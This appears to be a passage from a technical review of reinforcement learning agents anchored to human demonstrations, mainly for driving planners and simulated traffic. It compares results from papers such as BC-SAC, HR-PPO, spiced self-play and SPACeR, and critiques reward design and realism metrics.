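An agent can also behave strangely when it acts alone. Some designers penalize specific habits such as shaking and spinning, but they have to identify each one first. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, instead restrict the agent to movements learned from people. Their method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), trains a network to compress short sequences of human actions into a limited list of codes. A decoder uses a code and the current situation to produce a sequence of actions,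 nine long in the main tests. The agent then uses reinforcement learning only to choose the code.

They tested MAQ on a simulated hand with 25 human demonstrations per task, holding out about a tenth for evaluation. The table shows its effect on RLPD, the strongest of the three learning algorithms they tried. The similarity score measures how closely the sequence of situations in the agent's runs matches the sequence in human runs, allowing for differences in timing. A random agent scores 0, and a score of 1 means the agent's runs resemble human runs as closely as human runs resemble each other.

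| Task | Success, RLPD | Success with MAQ | Similarity, RLPD | Similarity with MAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 96% | 93% | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Hammer a nail | 100% | 56% | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| Twirl a pen | 62% | 42% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Move a ball | 14% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.27 |

MAQ increased similarity in every task, but average success fell from 68% to 52%. Guo and colleagues say the improvements came without a significant sacrifice in success, which is hard to reconcile with the hammer result. The two weaker algorithms succeeded more often on average with MAQ, perhaps because a short list of useful movements makes exploration easier.

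Nineteen people also watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was human. They picked RLPD 24% of the time and RLPD with MAQ 39% of the time. They would have picked an agent indistinguishable from a person 50% of the time, so they could still often tell the difference. In a separate test that compared agents and people in pairs, viewers preferred the MAQ agent in 71% of its comparisons and the human demonstrations in 74% of theirs.

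In the door task, the RLPD agent pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without gripping it. One viewer thought the hand was "glitching" through the handle. If so, the agent was exploiting the simulator's physics, which its 96% success rate did not show. With MAQ, the agent gripped the handle, turned it and pulled.

Nothing limits how often a MAQ agent uses a rare movement, including one that triggers a flaw in the simulator. The same is true of an agent that chooses the input noise for a frozen clone.

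## Driving: imitation and reinforcement in one planner

Unlike Diplomacy and Hanabi, driving has no score that matches what designers want, but there are many recordings of human drivers. Some planners (the programs that choose a car's path and speed) therefore learn mainly by imitation and use reinforcement learning to correct the mistakes that imitation leaves. Cornelisse and colleagues instead train mostly by self-play and use a little human data as the anchor.

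### What clones miss in rare situations

Behavior cloning penalizes a steering error only by how little probability the policy assigns to the human's action. The penalty doesn't account for consequences, though the same small error may be harmless on an empty road and serious next to a parked car. Recordings of careful drivers also contain few near-collisions for the policy to learn from.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their clone hit something or left the road in 4.35% of ordinary ten-second test segments and in 9.74% of the segments they rated as the hardest 1%. Training the clone on only the hardest 10% of the data lowered the failure rate on the hardest segments to 5.79%. Training it on only the hardest 1% brought the rate back up to 7.66%, probably because too few examples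 were left.

A clone may also learn to extend the car's recent path instead of reacting to the road, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RAD*. In most recordings, both behaviors would produce nearly the same path, so the training loss hardly distinguishes them.

### Rewards that favor bad driving

The obvious correction is a reward that penalizes crashes, but it has to weigh them against everything else that matters on a trip. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the rewards in 19 papers. For nine of them, it estimates the total reward for two imaginary trips, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards give the higher score to the trip that ends in a crash.

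One of the seven rewards comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earns 1 for each meter of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe the formula, loses at most 0.00002 for collision damage, which it earns back by moving a fiftieth of a millimeter. Under another of the seven, the car earns its speed in kilometers per hour every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting a pedestrian. At 30 km/h, it earns that back in a third of a second. A crash also ends the trip, so a competent agent still has a reason to avoid one. But neither reward gives the car a reason to stay parked when the trip is too dangerous.

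To find out how much danger a reward tolerates, Knox and colleagues calculate the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

p · (reward for a successful trip) + (1 − p) · (reward for a crash) = reward for staying parked.

If the three rewards are 10, −10 and −5, then p is 0.25, and the agent should drive even if almost three trips in four end in a crash. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The most cautious of them would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as those teenagers have. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.)

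The reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers also score particular behaviors instead of results. Some penalize lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One penalizes having the turn signal on. The racing agent's designers reported that rewarding it for staying near the middle of the track kept it from taking the best line through corners.

A larger crash penalty may not help, because an agent that still drives badly can learn that its best option is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually or starting with a policy that already drives well. Training a policy to imitate human drivers can provide that starting point.

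They studied the rewards on paper and did not train agents on them. They saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving agents, perhaps because designers had already removed the obvious ones. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error after seeing how their agents behaved, a method that can fix only the loopholes that show up during tests.

### Waymo's combined planner

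Lu and colleagues rely on imitation for driving habits and use the reward only for safety. Their planner, BC-SAC, maximizes

expected total reward + λ · average of log π(a | s),

where the average is over recorded situations s and the human actions a taken in them. The second term is a cloning loss on recorded situations, so in unfamiliar situations the reward has most of the influence. Lu and colleagues intend this, because those are the situations in which they trust the clone least. SAC, short for soft actor-critic, is the reinforcement learning algorithm. In practice, training alternates between the two terms, with one imitation update for every eight reinforcement updates.

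The reward adds two numbers at each step:

collision term = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road term = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0.

Here d is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. A car that stays at least a meter from both loses nothing. At the road edge it loses 1 per step, and a meter beyond the edge it loses 2.

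This reward passes the parked-car test, since a crash scores worse than standing still. But a parked car can score as well as a perfect trip because the reward gives no credit for progress, so the planner has to learn from the human recordings to move.

To find difficult scenes, the team trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labeled segments. It predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss when driving the segment in simulation. The team then ranked 4 million segments by this prediction. The table gives the share of test segments in which each agent hit something or left the road, after training on the hardest tenth of the data. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains in simulation, so the agent can learn to correct its own drift. Progress is the distance traveled along the route relative to the human driver.

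| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unselected | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement only (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

The unselected segments come from a separate set of recordings, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns. In the hardest 1%, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than reinforcement alone. In unselected traffic, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and made more progress. That difference in failures is within the variation across three random seeds (starting values for the random number generator), but it was larger when both methods trained on all the data, where MGAIL failed 2.48% of the time and BC-SAC 3.35%.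 In ordinary driving, then, imitation with practice in simulation did at least as well as imitation combined with reinforcement.

The SAC agent, trained by reinforcement alone, also drove unrealistically. Lu and colleagues plotted how often each agent and the human drivers used each acceleration and steering angle. SAC chose extreme values far more often than the humans, which the team links to swerving and abrupt acceleration. BC-SAC's plots looked much like the human ones. The plots are good evidence of jerky driving but a limited test of realism. The team gives no numerical distance between them, and a car could match the human frequencies overall while braking in the wrong places.

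The reward probably caused the SAC agent's slow progress. In one scene, the agent slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. BC-SAC also covered less distance than the clone. When the team added a small reward for progress, the car went much farther with little loss of safety, but a large reward made the results worse.

A closer look at 80 difficult scenes shows which failures remained. The counts add up to 40 for each method.

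| Cause of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping an object at the side | 8 | 16 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 2 | 8 |
| Running a red light | 1 | 2 |
| Entering another lane wrongly | 7 | 0 |
| A replayed car hitting the planner | 15 | 6 |

The reward penalizes side collisions and road departures, which imitation tends to fail to prevent, and BC-SAC had fewer of both than imitation did. The reward has no term for lanes, and BC-SAC was worse than imitation at keeping to them, so the cloning loss did not fully preserve this human habit.

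The collisions in the last row are partly due to a flaw in the test. The team used log replay, so the other cars cannot brake for a planner that drives more slowly than the original driver did. If I leave out those collisions and assume the sample is typical, BC-SAC's advantage over MGAIL in the hardest scenes grows from 38% to about 55%. But real drivers may also find it hard to predict a car that others keep hitting.

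### Fine-tuning a model of traffic

Another Waymo project applied reinforcement learning to a model that drives all the road users in a simulated scene. Such models provide the traffic in which developers test a planner, so they have to behave like people. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, first trained a model to predict recorded movements and then fine-tuned it with the reward

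−(distance from the recorded position) − λ · (1 if the vehicle is colliding, otherwise 0).

In this formula, λ is the weight of the collision penalty, not the anchor strength. The fine-tuned model stayed near human behavior because it started from the pretrained model and because the reward penalized every meter of distance from the recorded path. Fine-tuning used no KL penalty or frozen reference policy.

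The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public benchmark that scores how probable the recorded behavior is under the model's simulated runs. Higher scores are better, and a collision score of 0.863 is not a collision rate. The table covers the smaller of two models, which has a million parameters.

| Training | Collision score | Off-road score | Overall score | Average distance from recorded path |
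|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.490 | 6.3 m |
| Reinforcement only | 0.239 | 0.164 | 0.320 | 7.8 m |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 0.863 | 0.804 | 0.597 | 2.4 m |

When Peng and colleagues set the collision penalty's weight to zero, the collision score still reached 0.834, so over 90% of the gain came from practicing in closed loop with a reward for following the recorded path. A weight of 2 gave the best collision score. At a weight of 10, the score fell to 0.831 and the average distance from the recorded path rose to 3.1 meters. The team suspects that distance from the path gives the model a useful signal at every step, whereas collisions are rare and noisy.

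Fine-tuning made some of the movement less realistic. The score for turning speed fell from 0.504 to 0.451, and the score for acceleration from 0.235 to 0.219. The reward measures where a car is but not how smoothly it got there.

Fine-tuning with this reward may also have reduced the variety in the model's driving. If the recorded driver turned right at a junction where many people turn left, the reward penalizes a left turn, while a KL penalty would allow both. Before fine-tuning, the model's average run was 3.2 meters farther from the recorded path than the closest of its 32 runs. Afterwards, the gap was 0.6 meters. Less drift would also narrow this gap, so we can't tell from these figures how much variety the model lost.

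Fine-tuning made the traffic models only slightly more useful for testing planners. Peng and colleagues used each model to rank 64 planners and compared the result with a ranking from log replay. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.859 to 0.865 for the smaller model and from 0.845 to 0.866 for the larger one.

### RIFT and its frozen path generator

In *RIFT*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also train simulated traffic, but they reject the KL penalty. They argue that it would hinder users who want driving quite unlike the recordings, such as more assertive traffic.

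The model, pretrained on human driving, proposes a set of paths for a vehicle and scores each one. Fine-tuning in CARLA freezes the generator that proposes paths and trains only the part that scores them. The reward function rates every proposed path, and training raises the scores of those rated above the group's average. A limit on each update keeps training stable but, like PPO's, only slows the drift away from human behavior. The anchor is the frozen generator, which restricts the vehicle to paths learned from people, though the vehicle can often take a path that people rarely take if the reward favors it.

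The fine-tuned vehicles made 76% more progress than the pretrained ones. They had 6.8 collisions per kilometer, compared with 5.1 for the pretrained vehicles, but this difference is well within the variation between the three random seeds used to evaluate each method. The collision rates are high because the team selects vehicles whose routes conflict with the car under test. A version of Peng and colleagues' method had 4.1 collisions per kilometer and made 18% less progress than RIFT.

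Chen and colleagues did not test removing the KL penalty by itself. They compared RIFT with GRPO, a standard method whose usual objective includes the penalty, and RIFT made 11% more progress at a similar collision rate. But RIFT also limits updates differently, which has a large effect of its own. When RIFT used PPO's ordinary limit, still without the KL penalty, collisions fell to 2.0 per kilometer and progress fell by a third.

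Their measures of realism are also weak evidence of human-likeness, because neither compares the vehicles with human drivers. One tests whether speeds and accelerations follow a bell curve, and the other measures how far speeds are from a target set in the simulator.

### Planners that drive from camera images

The systems described so far receive the positions of other vehicles directly. Planners that work from camera images need a simulator that can show the road from wherever the car goes, so recent teams have reconstructed real streets. RAD, the planner of Gao and colleagues, alternates PPO updates in these reconstructions with cloning updates on recorded driving. Its reward penalizes collisions and any large departure from the human driver's position or heading, so removing only the cloning updates would leave part of the anchor to human driving in place. Gao and colleagues report a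 collision rate about a third of that of imitation methods, but this comparison shows the benefit of adding reinforcement and doesn't test whether keeping imitation helps.

Other planners combine imitation and reinforcement differently. *AXE* (2026), a challenge entry, first trains a planner to imitate recorded drivers by choosing among 8,192 candidate paths, then applies PPO in reconstructed streets. *PerlAD* (2026) replaces imitation with reinforcement for speed control, where the right choice depends on how other road users react, and uses the reward to adjust the probabilities of different steering paths. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) runs imitation and reinforcement in parallel. This raised an imitation planner's score from 84.0 to 89.7 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort, and the paper reports a larger gain than from the usual approach of imitation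 followed by reinforcement.

*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) directly tests the effect of the imitation weight. Its method, TrajHF, fine-tunes a path generator toward a preferred driving style while a cloning loss keeps it close to its original behavior. With a weaker cloning loss, the generator's average path moved closer to those of drivers with the preferred style, but its paths became less varied. The comparison does not cover safety, and *DriveDPO* (2025) criticizes TrajHF for not considering safety explicitly.

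### The price of less imitation

The table shows what happened when researchers removed or weakened the human part of the training. The Waymo figures are for unselected traffic.

| System | Change | Collisions or failures | Progress | Similarity to human driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-SAC | Remove the cloning loss | From 2.8% to 5.6% of segments | From 88% to 71% of the human distance | More extreme steering and acceleration |
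| Peng and colleagues' traffic model | Skip the imitation stage | Collision score from 0.86 to 0.24 | Not measured | From 2.4 m to 7.8 m from the recorded path |
| RIFT | Let reinforcement change the path generator too | From 6.8 to 7.8 per km | Down 17% | Not compared with people |
| TrajHF | Cut the cloning weight to a tenth | Not measured | Not measured | Average path 4% closer to the preferred style, closest path 8% farther away |

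Only TrajHF shows a tradeoff. In the first two systems, the agents without imitation crashed more and drove less like people, and RIFT's results weakly suggest the same.

This suggests that imitation mainly taught these agents to drive, rather than keeping them from exploiting the reward. If Waymo's cloning loss had been preventing an exploit, the agent trained without it should have earned more reward. Instead, that agent collided and left the road more often, both of which the reward penalizes. Its slow progress is closer to an exploit, because the reward gave it no incentive to drive faster.

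Too much imitation also increases failures. When Lu and colleagues varied the weight of the cloning loss, an intermediate value gave the fewest failures. With imitation alone, the car covers 98% of the human distance instead of 88%, but it fails more than twice as often in the hardest scenes.

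## Driving: self-play with a small amount of human data

Waymo's combined planner learned mainly from recordings, with reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes. Other researchers have reversed this balance by training agents to drive through self-play, over millions or billions of simulated steps, with a reward for little more than reaching a destination safely. A policy cloned from as little as half an hour of human driving serves as the anchor. The clone drives badly, but it can supply habits that the reward leaves out, such as how fast people drive and how much room they leave.

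### Self-play without human data

A designer can instead write those habits into the reward. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with Gigaflow at Apple. The agents drove 1.6 billion km in simulation in under ten days on eight GPUs. The reward favored reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying centered in the lane, and penalized abrupt movements and running red lights or stop signs.

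Each agent had its own random weights for these terms and couldn't see the other agents' weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. An agent trained this way can't count on others to share its conventions, which probably helps it cope with unfamiliar drivers.

Gigaflow beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks without training on any human driving. On the benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the team judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and Gigaflow's fault.

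Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in the reward that the team calls "minimalistic", and they consider such tuning laborious and brittle. The terms for lanes, red lights and stop signs also bring human knowledge into training, in the form of traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues built on the same ideas with a similar reward and got worse results on two of the three benchmarks. Their agents dodged stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

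### The first anchored self-play drivers

In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested self-play with a small amount of human data, using a method called Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO). The agent earned +1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The anchor was a policy trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. The simulator was slow, so training for 140 million steps on 200 scenes took five days.

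The table shows results from 10,000 unseen scenes. The other cars were either copies of the agent or recorded drivers in log replay.

| Agent | Other cars | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | Copies | 85.7% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| HR-PPO | Copies | 86.7% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Self-play without an anchor | Recordings | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| HR-PPO | Recordings | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
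| Clone | Recordings | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

The two self-play agents did about equally well when driving among copies of themselves. When recorded drivers replaced the copies, the unanchored agent's collision rate tripled, which suggests that it had relied on conventions that people don't share. HR-PPO's collision rate also rose, but only to about half the unanchored agent's.

HR-PPO left the road more often than the unanchored agent, probably because of the clone. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that off-road events became more common as they strengthened the anchor. The clone had learned from rounded actions that often took even the recorded drivers off the road.

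HR-PPO collided at least as often as its clone, but the clone reached fewer than half of its goals. Many of the clone's runs ended at the edge of the road, so it probably had fewer chances to hit anyone.

These averages understate the anchor's effect, because 73% of the vehicles in the training scenes never cross another vehicle's path. When paths did cross, the unanchored agent collided with recorded traffic 40–65% of the time. HR-PPO's collision rate with recorded traffic in these encounters was only 5–8 percentage points higher than with copies of itself. After watching 50 scenes, the team attributed this small increase to a more human-like driving style and larger gaps between cars.

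Anchoring may slightly increase collisions when copies of the same agent drive every car. In a check with ten random seeds on 50 scenes, HR-PPO collided 5.0% of the time in self-play, compared with 3.3% for the unanchored agent.

### Thirty minutes of driving and 63 years of simulation

Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a much faster simulator. They call their method spiced self-play because a small amount of human data has a large effect. They train the clone on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving, freeze it, and use a forward KL penalty with λ = 0.075 to keep the agent near it. The reward is still sparse, at +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training runs for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and copies of the agent control every road user, including pedestrians and cyclists.

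Training takes about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The agent starts from scratch, so retention can't explain its results.

In the main test, the agent drives the recording car in 10,000 unseen scenes while all other road users follow their recorded paths. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it. For comparison, the team tested SMART, an imitation model that predicts how traffic will move.

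| Training | Human driving | Success | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
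| SMART | 30 minutes | 37.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of an agent trained by imitation on 2,500 times as much data. More human data hardly reduced collisions further. But the overall success rate rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%, because the anchored agent left the road more often.

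Some of these off-road events may be false alarms, since the simulator counted even the recorded drivers as leaving the road about 1% of the time. An agent that follows human paths more closely will probably trigger some of the same false alarms.

Ten minutes of data was too little. At-fault collisions still fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% because the agent was in many more collisions that didn't count as its fault. The clone trained on ten minutes of data often gave the recorded action a probability of almost zero, so the anchor may have pulled the agent toward strange movements that led other cars to hit it.

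The 30-minute clone succeeded in 37.1% of runs among recorded drivers, while the agent anchored to it succeeded in 96.8%. A poor driver may still be a useful anchor because the penalty for departing from it is small. Where the clone steers toward a crash, the reward outweighs the penalty, so the clone has the most influence where several ways of driving are about equally safe. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't yet know how the correction works or how much it depends on the clone's quality.

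Training also used human data beyond the 30-minute anchor. Self-play took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, about 125 hours in total. With only ten scenes, the agent with the 30-minute anchor had at-fault collisions in 14% of tests. The variety of scenes therefore matters at least as much as the anchor, although maps and starting positions are much cheaper to collect than driving demonstrations.

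### Slower driving and gentler collisions

The anchor had its clearest effect on speed. The unanchored agent finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average (38 steps), while the anchored agent took 6.4 seconds (64 steps). With the anchor, the agent's average distance from the human driver's position fell from 13.3 to 5.6 meters along the road and from 2.4 to 1.3 meters sideways. In the team's videos, the unanchored agent cuts through narrow gaps and swerves around recorded cars, while the anchored agent keeps its distance and yields at intersections.

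Training rewards haste because each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1%. The goal is worth about 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Cornelisse and colleagues call this haste an undesirable side effect. When driving among copies of themselves, both the anchored and unanchored agents crashed or left the road in only about 1% of runs, so the unanchored agent earned more reward by driving less like a person. The anchor suppressed behavior that increased reward, which it did not clearly do in Waymo's combined planner.

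The evidence is weaker for the paper's own examples of alien driving, such as reversing to the destination or using the wrong side of the road, because Cornelisse and colleagues don't report how often either happened. They also mention driving sideways, but the simulator limits sideways movement for both agents, so the anchor can't be credited with preventing it.

The anchored agent's collisions were also less severe, as measured by how much each impact changed the car's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 meters per second, and the share of collisions above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The average change fell less, from 2.10 to 1.78 meters per second.

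These figures are not quite consistent. The paper also reports that 61.6% of the unanchored agent's collisions exceeded 5 mph. If 23.3% also exceeded 15 mph, the average must be at least 2.4 meters per second. The anchored agent had 62 at-fault collisions, so 2.0% is impossible, since one collision is 1.6% and two are 3.2%. The percentages probably come from a different set of collisions than the other figures. It is still plausible that a car that drives more slowly has fewer severe impacts.

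### Harder scenes and traffic that reacts

Most Waymo scenes require little coordination, so the team also selected the 200 scenes where the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. They ran each scene ten times with recorded traffic and ten times with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. All the self-play agents in the table trained on 50,000 scenes.

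| Agent | Success, recordings | At-fault, recordings | Success, IDM | At-fault, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 90.8% | 4.9% | 89.3% | 3.8% |
| 30-minute anchor | 93.1% | 2.6% | 89.0% | 2.8% |
| 3-hour anchor | 93.5% | 2.8% | 89.0% | 3.6% |
| 30-hour anchor | 94.9% | 2.1% | 90.8% | 2.2% |
| SMART, 52 days | 43.3% | 2.7% | – | – |

At-fault collisions were roughly two to five times as common as in ordinary scenes for every agent. The anchor still roughly halved them among recorded drivers. According to the paper's text, anchored agents beat both alternatives by the same margins as before, but the numbers don't support this for SMART. SMART's at-fault rate of 2.7% is about the same as that of the anchored agents, although it completed far fewer trips.

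Among IDM cars, two of the three anchored agents succeeded no more often than the unanchored one. These cars brake for a vehicle ahead, which prevents some of the collisions that aggressive driving causes with recorded cars. They also don't drive much like people, so it's unclear which of the two tests better predicts performance in real traffic.

### How the Waymo realism score works

An agent can avoid collisions without driving like a person, so researchers also compare its behavior with recorded driving. Most use the benchmark from *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), which defines realism as matching the full range of human behavior. The score has nine parts in three groups. The groups cover motion, interactions (such as collisions and the distance to the nearest object) and the car's position relative to the road. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop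 Traffic Modeling* (2026) lists the motion parts as speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.

For each part, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The agent drives the same eight seconds of a scene 32 times, with some randomness in its choices.
2. The evaluator builds a histogram of the results, for example of the car's speed.
3. It looks up the probability p that this histogram gives to the value in the recording.
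4. It combines these probabilities over the recorded moments as exp(average of log p), and averages the result over the road users.

The final score is a weighted average of the nine parts, as *ECoSim* (2026) describes. Even a perfect model can't score 1 on most of them. If people in a certain situation spread evenly over four speed ranges, a perfect model gives each range a 25% probability and scores 0.25 for speed. The score is therefore useful for comparing agents but hard to interpret by itself.

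The score can penalize valid driving because it counts only one recorded outcome per scene. In an example from *SPACeR*, the simulated car stayed on the road, but its map score was low because the recorded car had turned into a parking lot. An agent that turned into the parking lot in some of its 32 runs would have scored higher. Over many scenes, this rewards varied driving, which is sensible when real drivers vary.

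Errors in the recordings are a more serious problem. Noisy sensors can make two recorded cars appear to overlap, and the evaluator counts a collision as the correct outcome. An agent that collides in half of its 32 runs gives that outcome a probability of 50%, so it scores better than an agent that always avoids the collision and gives it a probability near zero. *SPACeR* shows a similar case in which the recorded car hits the edge of the road and an agent that stays on the road loses points.

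A high score therefore does not guarantee safety. In the spiced self-play experiments, the 52-day version of SMART scored higher than the anchored agent (0.755 versus 0.725) but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions in ordinary scenes.

### SPACeR and a stronger reference

*SPACeR* also trains its agents in self-play, but it anchors them to CAT-K, a large imitation model trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenes. CAT-K is a version of SMART with additional closed-loop training. The aim is to transfer CAT-K's realism to a much smaller network that can simulate traffic about ten times as fast. In the table, distance means the average distance from the recorded path in the closest of the 32 runs.

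| Agent | Realism score | Motion score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 m |
| HR-PPO, rerun by the SPACeR team | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 m |

SPACeR closed more than half the gap between plain self-play and the best imitator, and it collided and left the road less often than the imitators. It raised the realism of simulated pedestrians and cyclists from 0.648 to 0.729.

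An ablation tested the two human-likeness terms in its objective separately. With the task reward alone, the agent scored 0.70. Adding a reward for actions that are likely under the reference lowered the score to 0.69 and increased the agent's distance from the recorded path, from 14.4 to 21.1 meters. Adding the KL penalty instead raised the score to 0.73 and reduced the distance to 4.1 meters. A likelihood reward alone favors the most common action, which is a poor guide in situations where real drivers behave differently from one another.

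When the team removed the reward for reaching the goal and kept only the KL penalty and the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, the score rose slightly to 0.74. The KL penalty was enough to keep the cars moving, and they no longer had an incentive to rush.

The quality of the reference mattered little. The agent reached a realism score of 0.732 even when anchored to a small model that scored only 0.636. Cornelisse and colleagues likewise found that realism stopped improving beyond 30 minutes of human data. Closed-loop training appears to correct many of the reference's errors. The realism score may also be too coarse to detect the benefit of a better reference.

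The team then tested 38 planners in traffic driven by its agents. The planners' results correlated less closely with their log-replay results than when CAT-K drove the traffic, and the team takes this as a sign that its cars react more realistically. Peng and colleagues at Waymo, by contrast, counted a higher correlation with log replay as an improvement. Unrealistic traffic would also lower the correlation, so this result can't show that SPACeR's traffic is better.

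### Two different estimates of the anchor's benefit

In SPACeR's rerun, HR-PPO raised realism by only 0.006, from 0.710 for the unanchored agent to 0.716 for the anchored one. Cornelisse and colleagues report a rise from 0.680 to 0.725 with a very similar method. The two anchored agents' scores differ by only 0.009, so most of the discrepancy comes from the unanchored agents.

Longer training is one possible reason. Cornelisse and colleagues trained for 20 billion steps, while the SPACeR team trained for one billion. The unanchored agent's divergence from the clone grew throughout the longer run, so the anchor had more drift to prevent.

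The rerun also reduced the anchor strength from 0.075 to 0.01 because larger values made training unstable. At 0.01, the anchor hardly changed where the cars went, bringing them less than half a meter closer to the recorded path. The spiced agents' average distance from the human driver fell from 14.1 meters to 5.9 meters.

Overconfidence in the clone might explain the weak result. When the SPACeR team tried HR-PPO with its original controls, they had to set a lower limit on the clone's probabilities to keep the gradients stable. A shortage of human data can't explain the result, since the rerun's clone learned from Waymo's full training set and had a validation accuracy of 92%.

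The experiments also differ in other ways. SPACeR's agents choose among 200 short movements five times a second, while the spiced agents choose from finer controls ten times a second. SPACeR's main experiments also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, so even the unanchored agent had some contact with human behavior. Small differences between the papers' scores mean little, because the versions of CAT-K they tested scored 0.766 in one and 0.755 in the other. To find the cause, someone would have to vary training length and anchor strength separately in the same simulator.

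### Recordings as a stand-in for people

None of these agents drove among real people. Every test, including Gigaflow's benchmarks, replaced them with recordings or simple driver models, which introduces errors that can favor either kind of agent.

As in the tests of Waymo's planner, log replay can make a cautious agent look dangerous, because the recorded drivers can't brake for it. Counting only at-fault collisions corrects for this, but it also leaves out collisions where the agent stops where no person would and gets hit from behind. Recorded drivers also never yield, so an agent that forces its way into a gap will hit a recorded car where a real driver might have let it in. The results with IDM cars suggest that the anchor's advantage over plain self-play may be smaller in traffic that reacts.

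Agents can also overfit to the log-replay test. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly against recorded traffic, and in log replay these agents had an at-fault collision rate of only 0.2–0.3%, lower than that of any anchored self-play agent. When they drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. A low collision rate in log replay may therefore reflect skill at avoiding cars that never react. Self-play agents can't have learned this skill during training, so their log-replay results are more convincing.

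The choice of scenes also limits the tests. In many Waymo scenes, the recording car reaches its destination without having to coordinate with anyone, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a 2026 benchmark for how driving agents generalize that Cornelisse and colleagues cite. Average scores over such scenes are therefore a weak measure of whether agents follow conventions.

Driving customs also vary from place to place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) studies cities with no recorded demonstrations. Cornelisse and colleagues say it shows that anchored self-play can adapt a driving policy to a new city using local information such as road maps and starting positions. But maps don't show how assertively local people merge, so an anchor from another city could give the policy the wrong habits. The paper measures human-likeness with the Waymo realism score,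 so that score's flaws also affect its results.

*TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving agents without demonstrations, argues that an anchor like HR-PPO's ties the agent to recorded behavior and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. This matters most in emergencies, where the best maneuver may be one that few drivers have made. In tests so far, agents anchored to at least 30 minutes of human data collided less than the unanchored agent, but those tests contained few real emergencies.

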